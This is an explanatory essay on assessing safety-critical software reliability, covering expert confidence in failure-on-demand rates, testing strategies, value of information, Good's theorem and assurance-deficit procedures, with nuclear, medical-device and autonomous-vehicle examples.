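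Three of the experts gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was in SIL 2 or better, yet their beliefs implied an average pfd of 0.01, right on the boundary with SIL 1. At that level of confidence, a lognormal curve that peaks at 0.003 would have a mean of only about 0.005. Their remaining 10% of doubt must therefore have included some very high failure rates, with an average pfd of about 0.07 if the average for the other 90% was 0.003.

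The study makes an asymmetric distribution more plausible, which is all Bloomfield and colleagues used it for. It can't show whether the experts were right, because nobody knew the true pfd. The three doubters also matter out of proportion to their number. If each of them had put the pfd at 0.1, including them would have raised the average from 0.01 to more than 0.03 across all 12 experts.

### How bad the average could be

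An expert may be unwilling to draw a whole curve but willing to make a single statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000". Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the highest average consistent with a statement of this kind. Let y be the claimed limit and x the doubt, so that the expert has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is below y. In the worst case, the pfd is right at y if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if the claim is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

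(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the 99% statement, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, so the bound is about 0.0101. An expert who claims 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence can be sure only that the average failure rate is below about 1 in 99. Nearly all of the bound comes from the 1% doubt, so a stricter claim at the same confidence would hardly lower it.

The bound can test a kind of reasoning that engineers often use, as in the tenfold reduction in the claim for Sizewell B. According to Bishop and colleagues, a review of the rest of the plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough instead of the original 1 in 10,000, partly because a simpler backup system could take more of the load. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that because people were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure.

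The worst-case bound on the failure rate is x + y − xy, where y is the claimed rate and x is the doubt about that claim. To support a target of 1 in 1,000 with a claim of 1 in 10,000, the doubt can be at most about 0.0009, so assessors need 99.91% confidence in the claim. It was never clear how confident the assessors at Sizewell B were. For a target of 1 in 100,000, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in an even stricter claim, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who professed such confidence.

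The bound is severe because it assumes that a system that misses its claim will always fail. Suppose the expert could rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, so that the pfd is at worst 0.01. Then about 91% confidence in 1 in 10,000 would be enough to bring the average pfd down to 1 in 1,000. The good-or-bad system, at 90% confidence, falls just short. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of assumption but warn that it is harder to defend.

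A few passed tests help for the same reason, since a system that always fails can't pass even one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the highest possible average failure rate after a run of tests with no failures. For the expert who was 99% sure the rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000, ten passes reduce this figure from about 1 in 99 to about 1 in 2,200, and a thousand passes reduce it to about 1 in 9,600.

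The worst case changes as testing continues. After ten passes, the most damaging assumption is that the 1% of doubt falls on a probability of failure on demand of about 1 in 11, because such a system is dangerous but could easily have passed ten tests. Salako and Muhammad stress that no prior is conservative in general. The most cautious prior depends on the claim, the statistical model and the test results.

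Experts can also be confident that a program has no relevant faults. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, writes the estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the chance that the system is faulty times the chance that it fails if it is faulty. Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that the software was faulty and asked for tests to show a pfd below 1 in 1,000. Rushby points out that if they had accepted a 90% chance that it was fault-free, they could have reached the same figure with tests showing a pfd below 1 in 100, which at 99% confidence takes 460 tests instead of 4,600. But if the software did have a fault, people near the plant might be living with a pfd of nearly 1 in 100 instead of the 1 in 1,000 claimed in the safety case.

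### Balance and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from its weight. The balance is how far the favourable evidence exceeds the unfavourable, and it determines the probability. The weight is the total amount of relevant evidence on both sides, which the probability leaves out. Relevant new evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

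Keynes described two urns of black and white balls, one known to hold equal numbers of each colour and the other holding them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the evidence for that probability has more weight for the first. If someone draws ten white balls in a row, putting each one back, the probability that the next ball is white stays at one half for the first urn but rises well above that for the second.

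A test programme is sure to add weight of evidence, but it may not raise confidence. If the system fails at least one of the 500 tests, confidence that it is good falls from 90% to 31%, and the assessor is less certain which kind of system it is, despite having more evidence. Keynes gave a numerical example in which extra evidence similarly widens the spread of a quantity's plausible values. Averaged over the two possible results, weighted by their chances, confidence that the system is good stays at exactly 90%, just as the average pfd stays the same. Testing raises confidence when the system passes, which an assessor can't count on in advance.

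Keynes found it plausible that people should take weight into account when they act, but he could not think of a clear example and was unsure whether it had much practical significance. Peden (2018) notes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* that philosophers still have no accepted way to measure it. In the case of the two reactors with copies of the same system, two systems with the same average pfd but different amounts of evidence behind it pose different dangers. Ordinary probability can account for this difference if the assessor keeps the whole distribution instead of only its mean, so the case is not clearly the example Keynes wanted.

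Many people would rather bet on an urn with known proportions of colours than on one with unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the unknown urn can explain that preference. According to a 2018 survey of decision under uncertainty for the *Handbook of Rationality*, this is among the examples that have led economists, and to a lesser extent philosophers, to doubt the standard Bayesian account of decisions. A regulator with the same preference about reactors will want more evidence even when the average estimate of the failure rate is already low enough.

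### Expected risk or worst-case risk

Menon and colleagues found no consensus on how confidence should enter an ALARP argument. They thought it might be valid to use either the worst-case estimate of the risk or the expected risk, and left the choice to future research.

The choice makes a large difference for the good-or-bad system. Suppose "worst case" means a pfd that the assessor is 99% sure the system does not exceed. The worst case is then 0.01 before the tests and 0.0001 after 500 passes. It falls by a factor of 100, while the expected pfd falls by a factor of ten. If the assessor wants to be 99.95% sure, the worst case is still 0.01 after the tests, because a 0.08% chance remains that the system is bad. The ALARP test does not determine which percentage to use.

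According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), early American nuclear regulators could not calculate the probabilities of accidents, so they made conservative, worst-case assumptions that were meant to set an upper limit on the consequences. This allowed them to judge that a plant posed "no undue risk" without quantifying the risk that remained. They had no method for quantifying it until a study of reactor safety in 1975.

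Worst-case figures also distort comparisons between safety measures. Before the tests, a device that halved the pfd would be worth £545,000 a year on the expected figure and £5 million a year on the worst-case figure. An operator who always used worst cases would tend to spend the most money on the hazards it understood least, which may not be the ones that cause the most harm. Expected risk is better for cost-benefit analysis, provided that the analyst also considers how uncertain it is.

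Both figures are estimates of the risk. The system's actual probability of failure on demand was either 0.0001 or 0.01 before the tests and is the same afterwards, so testing never directly reduces the actual risk. Before the tests begin, the expected change in the estimated risk is also zero, but a run without failures then reduces the estimate to a tenth of what it was.

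## How evidence reduces risk through repairs and decisions

A test result does not reduce risk by itself, but people can act on it in ways that do. Actual risk depends on the system's failure rate and on how people use the system, so reducing it means changing at least one of these. An engineer may repair a fault that a test revealed, which lowers the failure rate. A regulator may refuse to let the system operate, or allow it only where a failure would do little damage. Developers who expect a hard test may also work more carefully, which lowers the failure rate before the first test runs.

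The same is true of evidence that doesn't come from testing. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues) gives the example of a program that should always return an answer, but whose code nobody has analysed for infinite loops. The analysis may support the claim, but it gives someone something to repair only if it finds a loop.

### Finding faults and repairing them

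Testers who want to improve a program usually pick inputs they expect to cause trouble, such as extreme values or inputs that exercise a rarely used part of the code. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls this debug testing and compares it with operational testing, in which the tester imitates real use and waits for failures. Most developers believed that debug testing was the better way to make software reliable, and only a small minority of companies relied on operational testing. But the faults that are easiest to provoke may not be the ones that cause failures in service.

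Suppose that fault i makes the program fail on a fraction qᵢ of real demands, that each test has a chance dᵢ of triggering it, and that programmers correctly repair every fault they see. After T tests, the expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the sum over all the faults of

qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

In operational testing, dᵢ equals qᵢ, meaning that a test is as likely to trigger fault i as a use in service is. The tests are therefore most likely to trigger the faults that cause failures most often in service. A debug tester may have a much higher chance of triggering some faults and a lower chance of triggering others. If the program has only one fault, debug testing is better whenever d is greater than q. If it has several, one method can be more likely to find a fault and still leave the program less reliable.

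For example, suppose a program has a common fault that causes a failure on 1 in 1,000 real demands and a rare one that causes a failure on 1 in a million. A debug tester with 1,000 tests spends half of them on an odd corner of the program where the rare fault causes a failure in half of tests, and the other half on ordinary inputs. An operational tester spends all 1,000 on ordinary inputs. The debug tester is practically certain to find a fault but has only a 39% chance of finding the common one. For the operational tester, both chances are 63%. After repairs, the expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 0.0004 with operational testing and 0.0006 with debug testing.

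In the extreme case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding and repairing faults, but the program hardly becomes more reliable.

The better method can also depend on the developer's goal. In another of their examples, one large fault causes failures on 1 in 100 demands and five small faults cause failures on 1 in 1,000 each. The developer wants to reduce the pfd from 0.015 to 0.01 with six tests, which requires repairing either the large fault or all five small ones. A debug tester aims one test at each fault, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. This gives a 97% chance of finding at least one fault but only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target. An operational tester has a 9% chance of finding any fault and a 5.8% chance of reaching the target. Operational testing is therefore more likely to reach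 the target, but debug testing leaves a slightly lower pfd on average, 0.0124 against 0.0144.

Which testing method reduces risk more also depends on the number of tests. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one fairly common fault, which debug testers are good at finding, and 19 rarer ones, which they nearly always miss. Debug testing gives the lower expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) for roughly the first 1,300 tests. After 10,000 tests, the expected pfd is 0.0007 with operational testing and 0.0019 with debug testing. The tester can't know when to switch methods, because that depends on faults nobody has found yet.

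Debug testing is the only way to improve a very reliable program further by testing. If a program fails on 1 in a million demands, 1,000 operational tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault to repair. But a debug tester can't tell how reliable the program is after a repair, because the test inputs were chosen for seeming likely to cause failures. The proportion of them that failed has no known relation to the proportion of demands that will fail in service. A developer who wants to improve a program and then measure its reliability therefore has reason to use debug testing first and then run operational tests on the repaired version.

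### What a repair is worth

In 1984, Ed Adams published a study of several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) summarises his data by the average time a single user would go between failures caused by the same fault.

| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of repairs | Share of failures a typical user would meet |
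|---|---|---|
| 1,580 years or more | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 15.8 to 500 years | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| 5 years or less | 1.4% | 53.7% |

More than three-fifths of the repairs therefore prevented hardly any failures. A user would meet a given fault from the most troublesome group about every 19 months, and one from the rarest group every 5,000 years, so repairing one fault from the first group prevented as many failures as repairing about 3,000 from the second.

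Cobb and Mills calculate that the next repair from operational testing adds 21 times as much to the average time between failures as the next repair from coverage testing, which tries to exercise every path through the code. They assume that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare failure as a common one, and the advantage shrinks as the common faults are repaired.

The IBM figures measure how often failures occur but not how much harm they cause. A failure that occurs only once in 5,000 years but costs £1 billion still has an expected harm of £200,000 a year, so a repair that prevents it may well be worth making. Rare faults also matter more in software with many users, since 10,000 people would together encounter a 5,000-year fault twice a year on average.

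Repairs can make a program worse, which the model of Frankl and colleagues leaves out. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from earlier attempts to fix something else. Cobb and Mills had a reason to stress this because they were promoting a method that does without debugging, but even occasional mistakes can outweigh the benefit of repairing a rare fault. Suppose 1 repair in 100 introduces a fault that makes the program fail every five years. Each repair then adds an average of one failure every 500 years, so repairing a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years adds ten times as many failures as it removes.

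A long list of repairs is therefore poor evidence either way about whether a program has become reliable. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) reports on two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later had almost no faults in service. One explanation is that the testers had examined those modules thoroughly and removed most of their faults, but had barely tested some of the others. Fenton and Neil could not check this because they had no data on testing effort.

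### Refusing a bad system

Evidence can reduce harm even if nobody repairs anything. The earlier system has a 90% chance of being good, with a pfd of 0.0001, and a 10% chance of being bad, with a pfd of 0.01. Suppose that it will face 1,000 demands in service, that each failure does £10 million of harm, and that deploying it brings £12 million of benefit, with both amounts measured relative to doing without the system. Suppose also that nobody withdraws it once it is in service.

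Without any tests, the expected number of failures is 1.09, so the expected harm is £10.9 million. Deployment has an expected net benefit of £1.1 million, so someone who cares only about the average outcome should go ahead, despite a 1 in 10 chance that the system is bad and will do about £100 million of harm.

Now suppose the assessor first sees the results of 500 test demands and rejects the system if it fails any of them. A good system would do £1 million of harm in service, but has a 95.1% chance of passing, so its expected harm drops to £0.95 million. A bad system would do £100 million of harm, but has only a 0.66% chance of passing, so its expected harm drops to £0.66 million. The average over the two possibilities is about £0.9 million. The rule reduces actual risk because it lowers expected harm whether the system is good or bad.

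The rule also gives up some of the benefit, because the system has only an 85.7% chance of passing. The expected benefit drops from £12 million to £10.3 million. After subtracting the harm, the decision is worth about £9.4 million, compared with £1.1 million without the test. The £8.3 million difference is the value of information, which is how much the test is expected to improve the outcome of the decision. An assessor who knew which kind of system it was could do only slightly better, at £9.9 million. Most of that gap comes from the 4.4% chance that a good system fails a test and the assessor refuses it.

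If the operator would deploy the system whatever the test results, the expected harm stays at £10.9 million, and the net value is £1.1 million minus the cost of the tests. A test run with no failures would still raise everyone's confidence that the system is safe.

Even an assessor who is willing to refuse a system may gain nothing from a test. With these figures, deployment is worthwhile as long as the average pfd is below 0.0012. An assessor who starts out 99.9% sure that the system is good, and learns only that it failed at least one of the 500 tests, will still be about 98% sure. The average pfd is then 0.0003, so the assessor should deploy the system. If the system passes every test, the assessor's confidence rises to more than 99.999%, and the decision is again to deploy.

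The value of a test also depends on who makes the decision. Suppose the operator receives the whole £12 million benefit but pays for only a tenth of the harm. After at least one failed test, the operator would expect to pay about £7 million, so it would still want to deploy. The test therefore has no value to the operator, although it is worth £8.3 million when everyone's losses are counted. The test reduces the harm only if a regulator, or someone else who takes the full harm into account, can refuse deployment.

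### Restricting its use

In this example, refusing to deploy the system after a failed test is right only because the alternative is full deployment. An operator could instead use the system where a failure would be less serious, or keep a person or a simpler machine, like the backup system at Sizewell B, ready to take over.

The operator might also be able to restrict the system, which would reduce the cost of each failure from £10 million to £1 million and the benefit from £12 million to £9 million. After a failed test, the expected harm under restricted use would be about £7 million, so restricting the system would be worth about £2 million more than abandoning it. This option would raise the value of testing before deciding from £9.4 million to about £9.7 million.

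But the operator could also restrict the system without testing it. The expected harm would then be £1.09 million and the net value £7.9 million, far better than unrestricted use without a test. The test would then be worth only about £1.7 million, because the restriction already prevents most of the harm the test would have helped avoid. A cheap and dependable restriction can therefore greatly reduce the need for evidence. Reducing the number of demands would not work as well here. After a failed test, each demand brings £12,000 of benefit and about £70,000 of expected harm, so even a short period of unrestricted use would do more harm than good.

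### Building with the test in mind

Developers may also change how they work because they expect a test. Suppose a supplier will earn £20 million if the buyer accepts its system, and could cut the chance of a bad system from 10% to 5% by working more carefully. If the buyer accepts every system, the supplier earns the same either way. If the buyer requires 500 passes, the extra care reduces the chance of refusal from 14.3% to 9.6%, which is worth about £940,000 to the supplier. The supplier has this incentive only if it believes the buyer will refuse a system that fails.

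In Cleanroom, the method that Cobb and Mills promoted, only the testers may compile or run the code. Developers must prepare for testing by establishing through logical argument that each part does what its specification requires. The testers then use operational testing on the result. Cobb and Mills report that this kind of argument left two to five corrections per thousand lines of code for later stages, compared with 10 to 30 when programmers debugged their own units. IBM typewriter software developed with some of these ideas had millions of users and no reported failure in more than six years.

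The method's advocates selected these results, and Cleanroom changed several things at once. The logical arguments may have improved the software even if nobody had expected a test afterwards, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from expecting one.

### Good's theorem

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains a proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Someone who can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well by making it, and better unless one option would be best whatever they observed.

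The good-or-bad system shows why. Each amount in this table is the net benefit of a choice after a test result, multiplied by the chance of that result.

| Result of 500 tests | Deploy | Refuse | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | +£9.36 million | £0 | +£9.36 million |
| At least one failure | −£8.26 million | £0 | £0 |
| Total | +£1.10 million | £0 | +£9.36 million |

Someone who decides without looking has to choose the same option in both rows, so the best available total is £1.1 million. Someone who looks first can choose the better option in each row. Adding up the best entry from every row can never give less than the total of any single column. In symbols, with P(e) for the chance of result e and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of option a after that result, the theorem is

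Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e)

By the same reasoning, more detailed results are worth at least as much as less detailed ones. The assessor above learned only whether any of the 500 tests had failed. After exactly one failure, the average pfd would be about 0.0008, which is low enough to make deployment worthwhile. An assessor who knew the number of failures could deploy the system after none or one, and expect a net value of about £9.5 million instead of £9.4 million.

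Good's result also bears on Keynes's question of why someone who already has a probability should care about the weight of evidence. More evidence may change what that person does. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result, apparently in response to Keynes, in a note he never published. The Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* lists the proof's assumptions. The observation must take no money or time and use up no other opportunities. It must not affect anything the decision's success depends on, which rules out a test that wears out a valve or lets an AI system do damage outside the laboratory. The decision-maker must also maximise expected utility and update beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Even then, the result holds only on average, since a good system can fail a test by bad luck.

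Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail when people can't tell exactly what they have observed. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, they can narrow it only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so they have reason to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and they lose. If the number is even, they have reason to bet on odd and lose again, so anyone who knows this in advance would do better not to look.

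The example depends on a disputed account of evidence. A person who knew exactly which three directions were still possible after the glance could work out that the hand was on the middle one. Ahmed and Salow reply that a supposedly obvious principle should not depend on the answer to a difficult question about perception. They instead defend the advice to make the choice depend on the answer to a question. A rule such as "deploy if all 500 tests pass, and otherwise refuse" does this, as long as the assessor can tell whether the tests passed.

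### The cost of testing and waiting

Evidence about safety usually costs money that could have paid for protection instead. Suppose the operator of the good-or-bad system can afford either the 500 tests or a device that halves the harm from each failure. For an assessor who is 90% sure that the system is good, the device is worth about £5.5 million and the tests £8.3 million, so the tests are the better purchase. For the assessor who is 99.9% sure and will learn only whether all the tests passed, the device is worth £550,000 and the tests are worth nothing. If a regulator required the tests in that case, the operator could not afford the device, and the expected harm would be £550,000 higher than with the device.

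The best number of tests depends on how quickly their value falls as their cost grows, and part of that cost may be delay. For the assessor who is 99.9% sure, deployment is worth about £10.9 million. If testing uses up a tenth of the system's useful life, the delay loses about £1.1 million of that value. If the system would have prevented accidents, the loss includes the injuries and deaths it would have prevented.

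RAND researchers tried to estimate this kind of loss for driverless cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017) describes how they compared allowing the cars on the road when they were 10% better than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% better. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, they found that allowing the cars at 10% could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. This saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the conditions they explored in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

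RAND modeled the effect of waiting for better cars, not of waiting for better evidence about the same cars. It assumed the cars were 10% better, which nobody could have established from deaths alone before allowing them on the road. At the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, cars that were exactly 10% safer would need to drive more than 20 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they were safer at all. That would take about a century at Waymo's spring 2026 pace. To avoid this delay, a regulator has to judge safety from more common kinds of crash, or allow a limited service and expand it as the record grows.

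Waymo's cars gathered most of their record in ordinary service, so the same driving produced both the evidence and the benefit. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 357 fewer crashes in which an airbag went off by the end of June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If a regulator had kept the cars out of ordinary service until they had driven 275 million test miles without a death, and people had driven instead, most of those crashes would probably have happened. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the first of those miles did not have these figures, and cars that were worse than human drivers would have caused extra crashes before anyone could be sure they were worse.

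## Weighing gaps in the evidence against the cost of closing them

The calculations for the good-or-bad system required a probability for every test result and a price for every outcome. People who assess real software rarely have either, but they can usually list what nobody knows about the system and judge which of these gaps could invalidate the safety case and which would be cheap to close. The idea of weighing these gaps, or assurance deficits, against the cost of closing them goes back to the argument about the protection system at Sizewell B.

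### Achieving reliability and demonstrating it

In a report dated October 1997 and published by the Health and Safety Commission in 1998, the study group of the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations distinguished achieving reliability from demonstrating it. This distinction affects what an operator and a regulator can settle under ALARP.

An operator may not know, for example, which programming practices will produce software with a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. It can discuss this with the regulator under ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) by comparing each practice's cost with how much it is likely to improve the software. The operator may also not know how much evidence it needs that the programmers followed those practices and that the practices worked. The study group considered that question to be outside ALARP "as currently understood".

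The same work can both reduce risk and raise confidence. A programmer who reviews a colleague's code may find a mistake, and removing it lowers the probability of failure on demand (pfd). The review also leaves a record, which is evidence even if the programmer found nothing. The group accepted that operators might sometimes have to take measures that raise confidence without necessarily making the system safer.

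The disagreement at Sizewell B was only about demonstrating safety, so ALARP did not help either side. The critics who wanted statistical tests could not argue that testing would make the reactor safer. The assessors could not argue that the tests would cost grossly more than they gained, because nobody could measure the gain. The cost was easier to estimate because, as the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations pointed out, engineers knew in theory how much testing a given claim required and by then had some practical experience of doing it.

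The purchaser's independent assessment of the protection system had already taken about as much effort as the supplier's development of it. In British defence projects, by contrast, purchasers tried to keep independent assessment to perhaps a few percent of the development budget. None of the railway applications the study group reviewed had used statistical testing to evaluate software, and the group thought some safety-critical railway systems would not get a licence to protect a reactor. It did not know why, and asked for this to be investigated.

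Part of the difference may be justified, since a reactor accident can do more harm than a train crash. But without a principle for how much demonstration is enough, nobody could tell how much of the difference was justified rather than habit.

Cost affected these decisions anyway. The group observed that operators tend to adopt cheap safety measures with little debate but are tempted to argue that expensive ones are not reasonably practicable. It thought this affected how far a plant exceeded the minimum standard, but not whether the plant met it.

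Engineers who don't consider early on what it will take to demonstrate safety may have problems later. At Darlington, a Canadian nuclear station, the design of the protection systems made it infeasible to show that a software change would do no harm. Once the systems were in service, nobody could approve any changes, even ones that would have improved the software.

### From "adequate" to "as confident as reasonably practicable"

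Bloomfield and two colleagues wrote in 2007 that the study group had recommended the principle of being as confident as reasonably practicable (ACARP), but that nobody had adopted it yet. Two of the three had been in the group, including Bev Littlewood, who chaired it.

The group's report is worded more loosely, however. Its eighth recommendation is that official guidance should recognise the importance of confidence within the concept of an "adequate" safety case, and should define adequacy clearly enough to guide decisions about how much confidence-building work to require. The recommendation does not mention what is reasonably practicable, and the report's list of acronyms includes ALARP but not ACARP.

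The two versions could lead to different decisions. "Adequate" suggests a standard that a safety case either meets or fails, whatever it costs to meet. Under ACARP, the standard depends on the cost. An operator who is already 95% confident might have to run more tests because they are cheap, while another could stop at 90% because the next small improvement would be extremely expensive.

Menon, Hawkins and McDermid discussed ACARP in 2009 in *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4: Towards Evidence-Based Safety Standards*. The British Ministry of Defence standard required the evidence in a safety case to be in proportion to the risk but did not specify how to judge the proportion. In the same year, Hawkins and Kelly set out a procedure for applying the principle in *Software Safety Assurance – What Is Sufficient?*

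### Finding the gaps and sorting them

The 2009 procedure begins while engineers are still building the safety argument. Whenever they state a claim, choose a way to support it or cite evidence, they ask what they would need to know to be completely sure of that step, and what part of that they don't know.

A report can leave many gaps even if every test passed. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the testers may have missed part of the program, departed from the procedure or tested the wrong version. The results may also have been corrupted before anyone analysed them. Each possibility is an assurance deficit until someone rules it out.

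The engineers then judge how far each gap could undermine the claimed risk position, the level of risk they want to claim for the system. One way to do this is to imagine doing the missing work and ask how likely the result would be to count against the claim, and how much of the safety case would fail if it did. A gap matters most when an unfavourable result is fairly likely and much of the safety case depends on the claim.

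Hawkins and Kelly sort the gaps into three bands, on the model of the bands for risk.

| Band | How far the gap could undermine the claimed risk | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | So far that nobody could justify the claim | Deal with the gap, or give up the claim |
| Tolerable | To some extent | Deal with the gap unless the cost is out of proportion to its importance |
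| Broadly acceptable | Hardly at all | Leave it |

Suppose a safety case relies on 4,600 passed tests, but nobody has compared the simulated emergencies with those a real reactor would face. The tests are almost worthless as evidence of the probability of failure on demand in service, so the gap is intolerable. If somebody has made the comparison, but using only a few years of plant records, the gap is probably tolerable, and the operator has to consider what better records would cost.

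### What takes the place of "risk reduced"

An ALARP calculation compares the cost of a measure with the harm it would prevent, and evidence seemed to prevent none. The 2009 procedure instead compares the cost of evidence with how much worse the risk might be than the operator claims. Hawkins and Kelly intended this comparison to be a qualitative judgement, but a numerical example makes it easier to follow.

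The earlier reactor has one emergency a year, £1 billion of harm per failure and a claimed pfd of 1 in 1,000. Nobody has analysed its protection program for infinite loops. The engineers think there is a 2% chance that it contains one that would freeze the program in 1 emergency out of 100. If it does, the expected harm is about £10 million a year higher than the claimed pfd implies. The 2% chance adds about £200,000 a year to the expected harm, or £8 million over forty years before discounting. If the analysis costs £300,000, the operator should pay for it.

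Nobody has verified the compiler either, which translates the programmers' code into instructions for the machine. The engineers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that it has introduced an equally serious fault. The expected loss is £1,000 a year, or £40,000 over forty years. Verifying the compiler would cost £2 million, fifty times as much, so the operator can leave this gap open.

If the operator would repair any loop that the analysis found, the £8 million is the harm that a perfect analysis could be expected to prevent, before subtracting the cost of the repairs. If the operator wouldn't act on a bad result, the analysis is worth nothing, even though the gap is just as important. The three-band procedure is therefore a rough value-of-information calculation, and it overvalues evidence when nobody has decided what to do about a bad result.

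The value of the analysis depends heavily on the estimated 2% chance of a loop. If the chance were 0.05%, the analysis would be worth £200,000. That is less than its price but not grossly less, so an operator held to the usual standard for safety measures would still have to pay for it. At 0.005% it would be worth £20,000, and the operator could refuse. The engineers have little basis for choosing between these probabilities, because nobody has checked for a loop. An operator that has to pay for the analysis also has a reason to prefer a low estimate.

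The procedure can't rank gaps that nobody has noticed. The developer in the earlier GPS example would not have listed jamming as an assurance deficit, and sorting the list more carefully would not have added it.

### Separate arguments about safety and confidence

In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues complained that engineers added material to a safety case if it had any possible bearing on safety. The resulting safety cases were often long and rambling, so readers could lose track of how a piece of evidence related to any particular hazard and could easily overlook a missing step. Hawkins and colleagues proposed separating the safety argument from the confidence argument.

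Assurance claim points link the safety argument to the confidence argument. Engineers put one wherever the safety argument relies on an assertion that certain smaller claims are enough to establish a larger one, that some background information is correct, or that a piece of evidence supports a claim. At each point, the confidence argument gives reasons to believe the assertion, shows that the engineers have looked for gaps in it, and explains why the remaining gaps are acceptable.

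Their example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the safety argument supports it by considering five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and an allergic reaction to the materials. A reader who accepts this argument also has to accept that the list of hazards is complete, that the design documents describe the pump accurately, and that the engineers have correctly described the patients and where they will use it. These claims aren't about how the pump prevents harm, so the reasons for believing them go into the confidence argument.

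The design documents might be inaccurate because a word processor corrupted them. The confidence argument gives two reasons to discount this possibility: nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor, and tests of the actual pump would expose an important error in the documents anyway. The documents might also no longer describe the pump because a patient altered it. The argument's reasons for discounting this are that these patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported any tampering, and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect it and raise an alarm.

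These replies vary in strength. Tests of the actual pump are a good reason not to worry much about the word processor, because they don't depend on the documents being right. The lack of tampering reports is weak evidence if patients who alter their pumps rarely tell the manufacturer, because there could then be no reports even if tampering were common.

Elsewhere in the example, the engineers divide insulin deliveries into those that the patient commanded and those that the patient did not. This covers every delivery by definition, so the step needs hardly any evidence. But some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and an attacker might send one. Unless the engineers define which group that delivery belongs to, they may leave the attack out of both halves of the argument. Here, looking for gaps in confidence leads to a hazard that someone can act on.

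### Four ways to deal with a gap

Engineers can respond to an important gap in the evidence without filling it. Hawkins and colleagues list four possible responses, and only some of them change the actual risk.

| Response | Example | Effect on actual risk | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Add a hardware backup | Falls if the backup works | Stays open, but less depends on it |
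| Change the operation | Limit the conditions of use | Usually falls | Matters only for the uses that remain |
| Change the argument | Add an independent source of evidence | None, unless somebody acts on what it shows | Narrows |
| Add to the evidence | Test more of the program's functions | None, unless somebody acts on a failure | Narrows |

Changes to the design or the operation are ordinary safety measures, so an operator can assess them under ALARP and compare them with the cost of more evidence. Suppose the reactor's software has a 90% chance of a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance of a pfd of 1 in 100. The average pfd is 0.0019, and the expected harm is £1.9 million a year. A perfect analysis followed by a perfect repair would reduce the pfd to 1 in 1,000 in every case, saving an average of £900,000 a year. A backup that fails on 1 demand in 10, independently of the software, would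 save £1.71 million a year.

The backup saves more because it helps whether or not the software has the extra fault. Once the backup is in place, the analysis would save only £90,000 a year. An operator who responds to every doubt about the software by seeking more evidence about it could easily miss this.

The backup needs evidence too, and it might not fail independently of the main system. But a simple device is easier to analyse than a large program. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations thought some plants might need a very simple backup, possibly one without software, because a system must be extremely simple before anyone can plausibly claim it is free of some kinds of design fault.

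### Confidence in proportion to danger

Suppliers to large military projects often use software that they wrote years earlier for another customer, so the purchaser had no say in how they developed it. The company that assembles the aircraft or ship may find that a supplier has provided too little safety evidence, and then has to do expensive extra work itself. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) applies the split between confidence and risk reduction to this problem.

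Their framework has five principles that apply to all software that could contribute to a hazard, however critical the software is. One requires the supplier to demonstrate that the software meets its safety requirements, and another requires the supplier to have looked for ways it could fail dangerously. How confident the supplier must be that it has satisfied the principles depends on how critical the software is.

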